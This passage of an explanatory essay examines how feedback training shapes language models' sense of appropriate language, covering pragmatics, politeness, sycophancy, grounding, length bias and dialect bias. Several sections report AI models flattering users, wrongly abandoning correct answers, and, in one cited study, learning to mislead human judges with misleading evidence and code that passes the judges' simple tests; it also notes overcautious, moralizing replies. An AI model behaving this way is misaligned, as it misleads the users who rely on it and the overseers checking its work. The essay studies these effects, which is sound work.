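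In three families of open models (Qwen, Llama and Olmo), the base model had a lower loss than its post-trained counterpart in almost every pair. Binz and colleagues express the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values. It was 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These effects are small: if the losses were normally distributed, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random loss from the post-trained model exceeded a random loss from the base model 53% of the time. But the gap was consistent, and it has grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in the third generation and 0.16 in version 3.5. Over the same period, the base models got better at predicting people.

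Post-training made models less human-like at language as well as at gambling tasks and logic puzzles. The decline was largest in psycholinguistics and reasoning. The language experiments included grammaticality judgments, implied meanings and the substitution of one word for another.

### How both findings can hold

Part of the answer is that the two groups measured different things. Suppose people get three types of sentence right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, and two invented models give the right verb these probabilities:

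| | Easy type | Middling type | Hard type | Correlation with people | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | | |
| Model A | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | None | 0.54 |

Model A does worst where people do worst, so its correlation with them is perfect. But it predicts far too few mistakes, and its loss is higher than the 0.69 from always giving even odds. Model B doesn't distinguish between the types of sentence but predicts about as many mistakes as people make. Model A therefore scores better on correlation across types, the measure that Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues used, while model B scores better on the loss that Binz and colleagues used. A model can match the average answer well and still miss the spread of answers around it. There is some reason to think that feedback pushes models in A's direction, since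 *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) reports that alignment training reduces the diversity of concepts that models express.

However, overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. Binz and colleagues also measured how often a model's most probable answer matched the participant's. Post-trained models did worse on this measure too, although greater confidence in the same answers wouldn't affect it.

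Post-training has also changed. When the GPT-3 models were made, it consisted largely of training on sample replies and raters' comparisons. Binz and colleagues found that post-training did almost no harm in the earliest Qwen generation they tested. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with that study, concluded that RLHF played an important part in bringing models closer to human behaviour. Developers have since put more effort into training models to give correct answers, whereas people often answer psychologists' questions incorrectly.

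*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) claims in its title that an aligned model does what one ought to do instead of what people do, but its results vary with the task. In matrix games, where two players choose at once and each one's payoff depends on both choices, the base version tracked people's choices better in many of the paper's pairs of models. In choices between lotteries, the aligned version often did better. This would make sense if people's choices are closer to what textbooks recommend with lotteries than in games against each other.

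Training after pretraining can also make a model more human-like. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model further trained on people's responses in psychology experiments. On tasks that were new to it, it predicted people better than it had before that training, with a d of 0.28. The direction of the effect therefore depends on what the training rewards. "Post-training" can include training on raters' preferences for kind replies, on correct answers to mathematics problems, or on transcripts of people's mistakes, and these change a model in different ways. Neither the GPT-3 studies nor Psych-201 isolates the raters' contribution.

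The difference between predicting and judging may matter even more. A base model continues a transcript, so it gives the response that this participant would probably give next. A post-trained model has learned to answer questions well, and it may treat the same gap in the transcript as a question addressed to it. *Should we train LLMs to be human*, a forum post about these results, asks whether a model that doesn't behave like people also fails to understand how people behave. The American norms study suggests that a model may stop answering as a person would and still know how people answer, because post-trained models estimated other people's ratings very well when the researchers explicitly told them to.

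If so, the loss would have little effect on a model's tact. A chatbot helping a bereaved woman cancel a phone contract has to know how she will take its reply, but it doesn't have to share her difficulty with "bunkpunk". Researchers could test this by giving one post-trained model the same items twice, first asking it to answer them and then asking it to predict what most people would say.

### Understanding what someone implies

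To reply appropriately, a speaker has to understand what the other person meant as well as what they said. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested language models on this with short exchanges. In one, Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday and he replies that he has to work. A model passes if it gives a higher probability to the statement that Juan's answer means no than to the statement that it means yes. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2% on the 600 test exchanges.

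Ruis and colleagues tested whether language models understand implied meaning. The base models at the time did little better than guessing, and models tuned on ordinary dialogue, or on standard benchmarks with one instruction per benchmark, did no better. Models tuned on a wide variety of instructions scored clearly higher. The researchers concluded that understanding implied meaning had not yet emerged from pretraining alone.

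Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, gave the same test to newer base models, and their results overturned that conclusion. In the table below, the last two rows come from their retest and the others from the original study, all without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Training | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Pretraining only | 57.7% |
| BlenderBot | Tuning on dialogue | 53.4% |
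| Flan-T5 | One instruction per benchmark | 60.8% |
| text-davinci-001 | Varied instructions | 72.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | Varied instructions and RLHF | 71.2% |
| GPT-4 | Not fully disclosed | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Pretraining only | 67.3% |
| OLMo-2-32B | Pretraining only | 75.5% |

By 2025, a base model could do better than OpenAI's tuned GPT-3 models had done three years earlier. Better pretraining could also produce gains that had seemed to come from tuning.

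The table shows no obvious benefit from RLHF either, since text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003 scored almost the same. But when Ruis and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, with the reasoning spelled out, text-davinci-003 rose to 83.6% and text-davinci-001 fell to 67.3%. GPT-4 reached 86.5%, level with the average person. Models persistently misread the exchange "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" followed by "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is a bus. With the reasoning spelled out, GPT-4 usually got it right. The later model may have gained an ability that the question alone didn't bring out, but OpenAI kept its methods secret, so nobody outside the company can say which part of the training was responsible.

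Yu and colleagues avoided that problem by using open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training: the base model, the model after it was trained to imitate sample replies, and the model after DPO. They also set a harder task. Each of their 1,300 items has two replies that say much the same thing in different ways. For example, if a colleague asks a man on a Friday whether he is going to the gym, he might answer that he has been slacking off lately and needs to catch up, or he might say, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one reply and when someone might prefer it to the other.

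GPT-4.1, acting as judge, compared the explanations with reference answers. Base models with seven or eight billion parameters scored about 6 out of 10, and models that had been through DPO generally scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons between the last two training stages, the judge preferred the DPO model's explanation to the imitation-trained model's in all six model families and sizes, with win rates from 55% to 92%. The gains from DPO included more attention to social roles, politeness and what suits the context. Imitation had mainly helped models work out what the speaker meant.

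This is the best evidence so far that training on comparisons adds something to a model's grasp of appropriateness beyond what imitation provides. But GPT-4o drafted the reference answers, which the researchers then checked, so a model that had learned to write like a polished chatbot might have won partly on style. Yu and colleagues had people rate a sample of the same explanations, and these ratings agreed reasonably well with GPT-4.1's, but people may like polish too. The task also tests the ability to explain tact more than tact itself, and many tactful people would explain the gym remark badly.

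*Understand the Implication* (2025) trains models more directly on implied meaning, using written reasoning that leads from an indirect answer to what the speaker meant. It compares training by imitation with training by DPO. Using the same task for both methods makes it easier to separate the effect of DPO's comparisons from the effect of the training material.

### Kindness against honesty

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied how a speaker chooses what to say when a friend asks how their cake tastes and it deserves one star out of five. The speaker can choose from four descriptions, such as "amazing", and their negations, such as "not amazing".

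To analyse the choices, the researchers used a mathematical model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues had developed for people. It gives each remark a utility, a score for how well the remark serves the speaker's goals:

U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre

U_inf is the log probability that the listener will work out the true rating. U_soc is the number of stars the listener will, on average, believe the cake got. U_pre measures how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to be known for. The ω's are the weights the speaker gives to these goals. The speaker's probability of choosing a remark grows exponentially with its utility.

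A simplified example with invented numbers, leaving out U_pre, shows how the weights decide what a speaker says about the one-star cake:

| Remark | Chance that the listener infers one star | Average stars inferred | U when honesty weighs 0.8 and kindness 0.2 | U at 0.5 each | U when honesty weighs 0.2 and kindness 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 0.80 | 1.2 | **0.06** | 0.49 | 0.92 |
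| "Not amazing" | 0.30 | 2.4 | −0.48 | **0.60** | 1.68 |
| "Good" | 0.02 | 4.0 | −2.33 | 0.04 | **2.42** |

A blunt speaker calls bad work "terrible", a flatterer calls it "good", and someone who cares equally about honesty and kindness calls it "not amazing". Yoon and colleagues found that people behave much like this. Participants asked to be both informative and kind used indirect remarks such as "not amazing", which partly met both goals.

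Researchers can run the calculation backwards and infer the weights from the remarks that a person or a language model chooses. Murthy and colleagues did this for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Telling the models to be informative, or to make the listener feel good, moved their weights in sensible directions, but much further than the same instructions had moved people. One measure runs from 0, for a speaker who wants to come across as purely kind, to 1, for one who wants to come across as purely informative. People told to be informative scored 0.49, and people told to be kind scored 0.37. Models swung much more widely between the two instructions. A person asked to be kind about a cake still holds on to some honesty, while a model given the same request tends to let it go. (When told to make someone feel good, the models also showed the pattern that the researchers had expected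 of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.)

The models' weights for conveying information rose and fell across the instructions much as people's did, but their weights for kindness and self-presentation did not. So although the models could be polite, they did not balance the motives behind politeness the way people do.

In a second experiment, Murthy and colleagues followed two open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, through preference training. They trained each model on each of two sets of comparisons, using either DPO or PPO (the usual reinforcement learning procedure for RLHF), for eight combinations in all. Anthropic's set contains human judgments and emphasizes helpfulness and harmlessness, while UltraFeedback is synthetic and emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions. The models changed most in the first quarter of training. Those trained on the human judgments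 ended up giving more weight to kindness, and those trained on UltraFeedback gave more weight to information.

The starting model mattered more than either the comparisons or the method. Qwen began more informative than Llama and remained so whatever the researchers trained it on, as the idealised formula for preference training would lead one to expect. This doesn't show that pretraining matters more than feedback, because the developers of both models had already post-trained them. The researchers also made only one pass through the comparisons, and longer training might have changed the models more.

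### From a verdict to a reply

The cake experiment comes closest to testing what a model itself would say. Murthy and colleagues asked what a character in the story would say, and also rephrased the scenes in the first and second person so that the model chose a remark for itself. But their main comparisons average over these versions, so they don't show whether a model would say what it expects others to say. Choosing from eight remarks is also much easier than writing to a friend about her cake, where the writer could praise the icing, ask about the recipe or change the subject.

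None of the other experiments shows whether a model acts on what it has learned about people's judgments. Strimling and colleagues' models predicted an average. The GPT-3 models chose between two verbs or judged a sentence, and the models in the tests of implied meaning interpreted what somebody else had said. Psych-201 measures how well a model predicts individual responses, not what it would say in its own conversations. The raters who compared InstructGPT's replies with GPT-3's did judge what the models wrote, but by much the same standard that OpenAI had used to train InstructGPT.

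The user who has asked for no more condolences would make a good test case. Researchers could ask a model how she would react to another expression of sympathy and whether offering one would be appropriate. They could also send it her messages in a fresh conversation and read its reply. If the model answered both questions correctly but still opened with "I'm so sorry for your loss", it would be able to judge what is appropriate without applying that judgment to its own replies. People should take the same test, since they sometimes say things they know they shouldn't.

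## Where pleasing raters departs from using language appropriately

Suppose the woman whose father has died tells a chatbot that she has barred her brother from the funeral because he never visited their father in the hospital, and asks whether she was right. A good friend would probably say that her anger made sense, then ask whether her brother had known how ill their father was. A flatterer would tell her that she owes him nothing. She may prefer the flatterer's reply tonight but regret following it a year later. If training rewards the reply she prefers at the time, a chatbot can learn to give it even though it could predict what the friend would say.

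### Agreement that the situation doesn't call for

Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses a claim, a preference or a user's view of themselves when the context calls for correction or resistance. This is hard to measure because somebody has to judge whether the agreement was appropriate.

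Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), the study that made the problem widely known. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. When a user answered a reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

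To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published collection of human judgments. GPT-4 labelled how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about 6%, and the raters also favoured truthful replies.

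Training can turn raters' weak preference for agreeable replies into a strong tendency in the model. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded 18,060 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with ties in the rest, which gives odds of 1.43 to 1. Suppose a reward model learned exactly these odds, and a chatbot started out equally likely to give either reply. Under the idealised formula for preference training, the probability of the agreeable reply would rise to 59% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.1, because a β of 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power. Real replies differ in more than agreeableness, and raters' other preferences can favour the less agreeable reply. Sharma and colleagues found that optimising replies against Claude 2's reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

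One proposed remedy works on the reward itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) locates the root cause in the preference data but considers it often infeasible to remove the bias there, so it subtracts a penalty for agreement during training:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)

Here A measures how far reply y agrees with the user, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement. For a user like the bereaved woman, the detector would also have to distinguish deserved agreement from undeserved. Otherwise, the method would penalize a reply that agreed her anger made sense.

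In April 2025, OpenAI learned how much the choice of feedback matters when it released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

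Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. A few testers' sense of appropriateness was a better guide here than a much larger number of clicks. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the earlier version and promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. Since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, the episode doesn't show how much harm the buttons did on their own.

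### Being on the user's side

The question about the brother has no answer that a researcher can look up. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to such cases using the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A socially sycophantic reply protects the user's face too much, for example by withholding a correction the user needs. When asked for personal advice, eight models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, compared with 60%. One user had left rubbish hanging from a branch in a park with no bins. GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up, while the human reply explained that the park had no bins because visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home.

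A later study by the same group measured how such replies affect people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the writer was at fault in a quarrel. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one came away about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies as better and were more inclined to use it again. An exploratory analysis in the 2025 preprint of the paper found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person.

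More flattery does not always please users more. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions about investments, donations, public policy and other matters, some of them after chatting with an AI. The ordinary chatbot supported what the participant was already inclined to do in 62% of its arguments. A version instructed to be more sycophantic did so in 77%, and participants found that version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary chatbot also moved people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, though 82% of the experts surveyed had predicted that it would drive them apart.

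Cheng and colleagues compared a reply that took the user's side with one that didn't, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with an even more flattering one. People seem to like some agreement but tire of more. They may also want agreement more in a family quarrel than when choosing investments.

### Which stage of training teaches it

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, but until recently few had compared models before and after it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did so with three families of open models whose developers had released a version from each stage. After imitating sample replies, and before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Three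 of those four cases came from OLMo 3, so this family gives the least favourable picture of preference training:

| What the test counts as sycophantic | Base model | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer after a rebuttal | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agreeing with an opinion the user has stated | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
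| Protecting the user's self-image in advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

(The last stage rewarded answers that a program could check, so the jump from 81.8% to 93.5% did not come from raters' opinions.)

This doesn't rule out the possibility that raters contribute to sycophancy. Yang and colleagues extracted an internal direction for sycophancy from each model, and in all three model families the replies that won comparisons scored higher on it than those that lost. The sample replies also came partly from leading commercial models that had been through preference training, so some human judgments may have influenced the studied models indirectly. The studied models were also small, with three to eight billion parameters.

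Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, show that part of the confusion comes from counting only changed answers. They measured how firmly a model held its answer before the user suggested another one:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The push is how much the suggestion shrinks this gap, and a model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and the user's 0.1, a gap of 2.08. Another gives them 0.5 and 0.3, a gap of 0.51. A push of 1 changes the second model's answer but not the first's, even though both models gave the user's opinion the same weight.

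By this measure, deferring to claims in the prompt and giving in to objections have different origins. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable source's, which is often sensible. Base models rarely dropped an answer merely because the user objected, but every post-trained model showed this habit. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones, as a person would when giving in to avoid an argument. Base models gave way far more often in Yang and colleagues' test, but there the user escalated to justifications and citations.

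### What the newest models do

Conlon and Schwardmann found some sycophancy in every model they tested. They sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026), a Russian journalist, reports that Stanford researchers retested 50 known quirks on twenty language models released since mid-2024. Nearly half the quirks had practically vanished, but the tendency to agree with the user had grown.

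Different tests can easily produce such a conflict. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave eleven recent models 240 moral dilemmas, pushed back on their verdicts, and compared the results with conversations without pushback. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the verdict without giving one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. Across the models, the ranking on one kind of pressure barely predicted the ranking on the other. Neither kind shifted Claude Opus 5's verdicts. On arithmetic, Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself while another abandoned correct answers without any visible work, a difference that a simple count of changed answers misses.

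A model's tendency to agree also depends on the subject. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that models tend to keep their answers when they can check them and defer when checking is hard, and that all of them endorse personal choices, though to widely varying degrees. The woman's decision about her brother is a personal choice.

Developers can overcorrect for sycophancy. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A poorly designed test can encourage overcorrection. *FIGS* (2026) points out that the test of social sycophancy counts warmth as sycophancy whether or not the situation calls for it, so "removing it looks optimal". The bereaved woman, for example, needs some warmth even from a chatbot that disagrees with her.

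### Fewer questions, more confidence

A friend would ask about the brother before giving advice. Linguists call this grounding, the work speakers do to make sure they understand each other, such as asking clarifying questions and acknowledging what the other person has said. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, had language models write the next turn in real conversations between people, including teaching sessions and emotional support chats. The models' turns were about three-quarters less likely than people's to contain grounding. Shaikh and colleagues also tracked models during training and found that common preference data reduced grounding further.

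Raters usually see one reply at a time, and a full answer looks more helpful than a question. They don't have to deal with the consequences when the answer rests on a wrong guess. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this discourages models from asking clarifying questions. They simulated how the conversation would continue after each reply and preferred the reply that led to the right answer for the various things the user might have meant. On ambiguous questions, models trained on these preferences did 5% better than models trained in the standard way, on a combined measure of accuracy and coverage. The gain is modest, but it came from comparisons of the usual form that took later turns into account.

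Raters also seem to dislike expressions of doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that language models rarely expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. Users still relied heavily on the answers. The researchers traced the problem to preference data, which was biased against replies that expressed uncertainty. A doctor who says "I think so, but I'd want to check" is often speaking more appropriately than one who just says "Yes", but a reward model trained on such data will tend to score the second reply higher.

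This bias can be reduced. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models gave higher scores to confident replies regardless of their quality. They adjusted the reward so that confidence raised the score only when the reply was good. The resulting models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better, and their performance stayed about the same. The bias can also favor hedging, as InstructGPT's hedged answers to simple questions suggest.

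A model can also persuade raters by hiding the faults in its replies. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each result was correct. RLHF made the models better at convincing these judges but not at the tasks themselves. The rate at which judges accepted wrong work rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. The models had learned to cite misleading evidence and to write faulty code that passed the judges' own simple tests. Nobody had asked the models to deceive, and a method for detecting models deliberately trained to mislead did not work on these.

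Giving judges more help is a promising alternative. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to questions about texts that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help. The experiment didn't use these judgments to train a chatbot, and a model trained on them might still learn to exploit the judges' remaining mistakes.

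### Length, favourite words and familiar text

Raters comparing replies tend to prefer longer ones. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that much of the rise in reward during RLHF came from models writing more. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over imitation. A longer reply may well be better when someone asks for an explanation of a mortgage, but it is usually worse when a widow asks what time the registry office opens.

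Length is easy to count, which makes it one of the easier faults to correct. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous chatbots, adopted a correction that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) describe in *Does Style Matter?*. They added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ · d)

Here d is how much longer A is than B, in standard units, and γ is how strongly length influences voters. If γ were 0.25, a reply one unit longer would win 56% of votes against an equally good one. The calculation also included headings, lists and bold text, but length had by far the largest effect. After controlling for style, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Engineers can add the same term when training a reward model, so that r no longer has to account for the effect of length. But they have to know which feature to subtract, and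 subtracting length would be wrong where the situation calls for a long reply.

Some preferences concern single words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared a base version of Llama with its tuned version to find words that the tuned one used much more often. They then showed people pairs of texts, one with such words and one without, imitating the way developers collect preferences. The participants systematically preferred the texts with the words. A rater has no reason to object to "delve" or "intricate" in a single reply, and the overuse appears only across thousands of replies, which no single rater reads. Juzek and Ward's procedure would let a developer find overused words before release, though they did not train a model to avoid them.

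Raters' taste for familiar text has a wider effect. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF made models' replies considerably less varied than imitation did, although it helped the models cope with unfamiliar requests. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer an explanation. Psychologists have long known that people like what is familiar and easy to process. In preference data, Zhang and colleagues found that raters favoured text that a base model considered more probable, even between replies of similar correctness. They write the learned reward as the true quality of the reply plus a bonus for typical text:

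r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

Putting this into the formula for the best chatbot gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(x, y)/β )

The exponent on the starting probability is now greater than one, so training exaggerates the model's existing tendencies. Suppose a model has three equally good ways to open a letter of condolence, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6 and the probabilities become 0.95, 0.04 and 0.004. Each letter is still appropriate by itself, but if twelve of a dead man's colleagues use the same chatbot, his widow may receive eleven letters that begin the same way.

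The model can still produce the other openings. Zhang and colleagues recovered many of them by asking the model for several replies at once, along with the probability of each, which made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. This changes how people prompt the model but does not remove the raters' bias.

### Whose standard the model learns

A reward model has to learn somebody's standard of good language. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models treat African American Language fairly by comparing their scores for texts in this variety with their scores for matching texts in mainstream White English. (Hofmann and colleagues, who found covert prejudice in the chatbots themselves, call the variety African American English.) The reward models often gave the African American texts lower scores, and their agreement with human preferences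 was about 4% worse on these texts. Even when the user wrote in African American Language, the reward models gave higher scores to replies in the mainstream variety.

A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer such a user in mainstream English. That might suit some users, who could find a machine's imitation of their dialect insulting. But a reward model that gives the dialect itself lower scores can't distinguish those users from people who would welcome replies in it. Mire and colleagues identified the bias but didn't test a remedy. An obvious one to try would be recruiting more raters who speak the dialect, as long as their judgments weren't then lost by averaging them with everyone else's.

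Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people judge by different standards and the data don't record which standard each person used, ordinary preference learning ranks replies by the Borda count, a voting rule. In effect, it ranks each reply by how often it beats the other replies, averaged over all the raters.

Suppose 55% of raters think a chatbot should answer a bereaved user plainly. They like a plain reply best, one with a short condolence next and one with a long condolence least. The other 45% like the short condolence best, the long one next and the plain reply least:

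| Reply | Wins against plain | Wins against short condolence | Wins against long condolence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Short condolence | 45% | | 100% | 72.5% |
| Long condolence | 45% | 0% | | 22.5% |

The reward model will rank the short condolence first, although most raters prefer the plain reply to it. If the engineers had never included the long condolence, the plain reply would have come first. The ranking depends on which other replies happened to be in the data, and none of the raters would know that. A compromise may be sensible here, since nobody much minds a short condolence, but it is less sensible when one group finds a joke funny and another finds it cruel.

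Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that the reward model should predict a range of scores for each reply. A wide range can mean that people are judging by different standards. They tested this on the HH-RLHF dataset, for which Anthropic had asked some raters to choose the more helpful reply and others to judge harmlessness. Their method detected this hidden difference, and avoiding replies with a serious risk of a low score made the chatbot harder to trick into harmful answers. The method still can't identify which standard a particular user holds.

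### Bad judgments or a limit on judgments

Developers might reply that these are faults in how they have collected judgments, and that better raters with more context and clearer instructions would remove them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. Besides HH-RLHF, they graded votes from Chatbot Arena and judgments from Community Alignment, a collection that samples people in five countries to study their differing values. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

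| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Voters in Chatbot Arena strongly favoured replies that agreed with users who were wrong about a moral or personal matter, while raters for Community Alignment slightly favoured replies that disagreed. The collections also differ in their prompts and replies, so the choice of raters may explain only part of the contrast. Still, a general human preference for flattery would have shown up in all three collections.

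A reward model can also score replies by a better standard than the one it normally uses. Sharma and colleagues added an explicit request for truthful answers to the conversation that Claude 2's reward model was scoring. Choosing replies by the new scores gave more truthful results than choosing by the ordinary ones. The Reddit forum likewise shows that many human judgments resist flattery. Its members readily told writers that they were in the wrong, but the members weren't the ones being flattered. A developer who asks only the flattered users will miss such judgments.

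Better feedback has reduced several of these departures. Rewards that took accuracy into account brought models' confidence closer to their accuracy, and comparing replies by how the conversation might continue led models to handle ambiguous questions better. Withdrawing the GPT-4o update, which had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, restored more balanced replies. Sycophancy also fell from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, but feedback may not be the reason, since the two models differ in other ways too. Across the industry, sycophancy has not clearly declined since 2024.

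Changing the raters would not remove all of these problems. Bhattacharjee and colleagues replaced them with an AI judge that scored replies for qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, and inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with rubrics that de-emphasized those qualities. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 finished models, without further training. Most people probably like familiar text, so more carefully selected raters would still pass on that preference. Raters also can't account for facts missing from the conversation, such as whether the brother knew how ill his father was.

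When raters disagree, there may be no mistake to correct. If 55% of competent raters want a plain reply to a bereaved user and 45% want a condolence, more data will only make those percentages more precise. A person who knew the user would choose based on what she was like. A chatbot could ask her which she prefers or infer it from how she writes, but to learn to do either, it needs judgments that record whom each reply was for.

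## How people acquire a sense of what is appropriate to say

Suppose a four-year-old at her grandfather's funeral asks her grandmother, "Are you going to die next?" Her grandmother laughs, her aunt looks horrified, and her mother takes her aside to explain that Granny is very sad today. If children learn what is appropriate to say largely from varied reactions like these, then training a model on raters' judgments resembles a process that works in people. If they depend instead on innate knowledge, the model may need a substitute for it that raters' judgments don't provide.

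Linguists have argued about inborn knowledge since the 1960s, mainly about grammar, and the case for it is much stronger there than for manners of speech. English-speaking children all end up turning complicated sentences into questions the same way, though hardly anyone teaches them how. Manners differ between countries and can change within a lifetime, and parents spend years teaching them.

### Grammar and the poverty of the stimulus

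Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus is that children know things about their language that they could not have learned from what they hear. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* gives the textbook example. English speakers make a question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb (a word such as "will" or "can") to the front, so "The boy who can swim will win" becomes "Will the boy who can swim win?" A child who hears "The boy will win" and "Will the boy win?" might instead conclude that the first auxiliary in the sentence moves, but that rule would produce "Can the boy who swim will win?"

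Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the reasoning in five steps:

1. A learner has to find the right rule among many possible ones.
2. What the learner hears is limited, noisy and sometimes ambiguous, so it doesn't eliminate most of the wrong rules.
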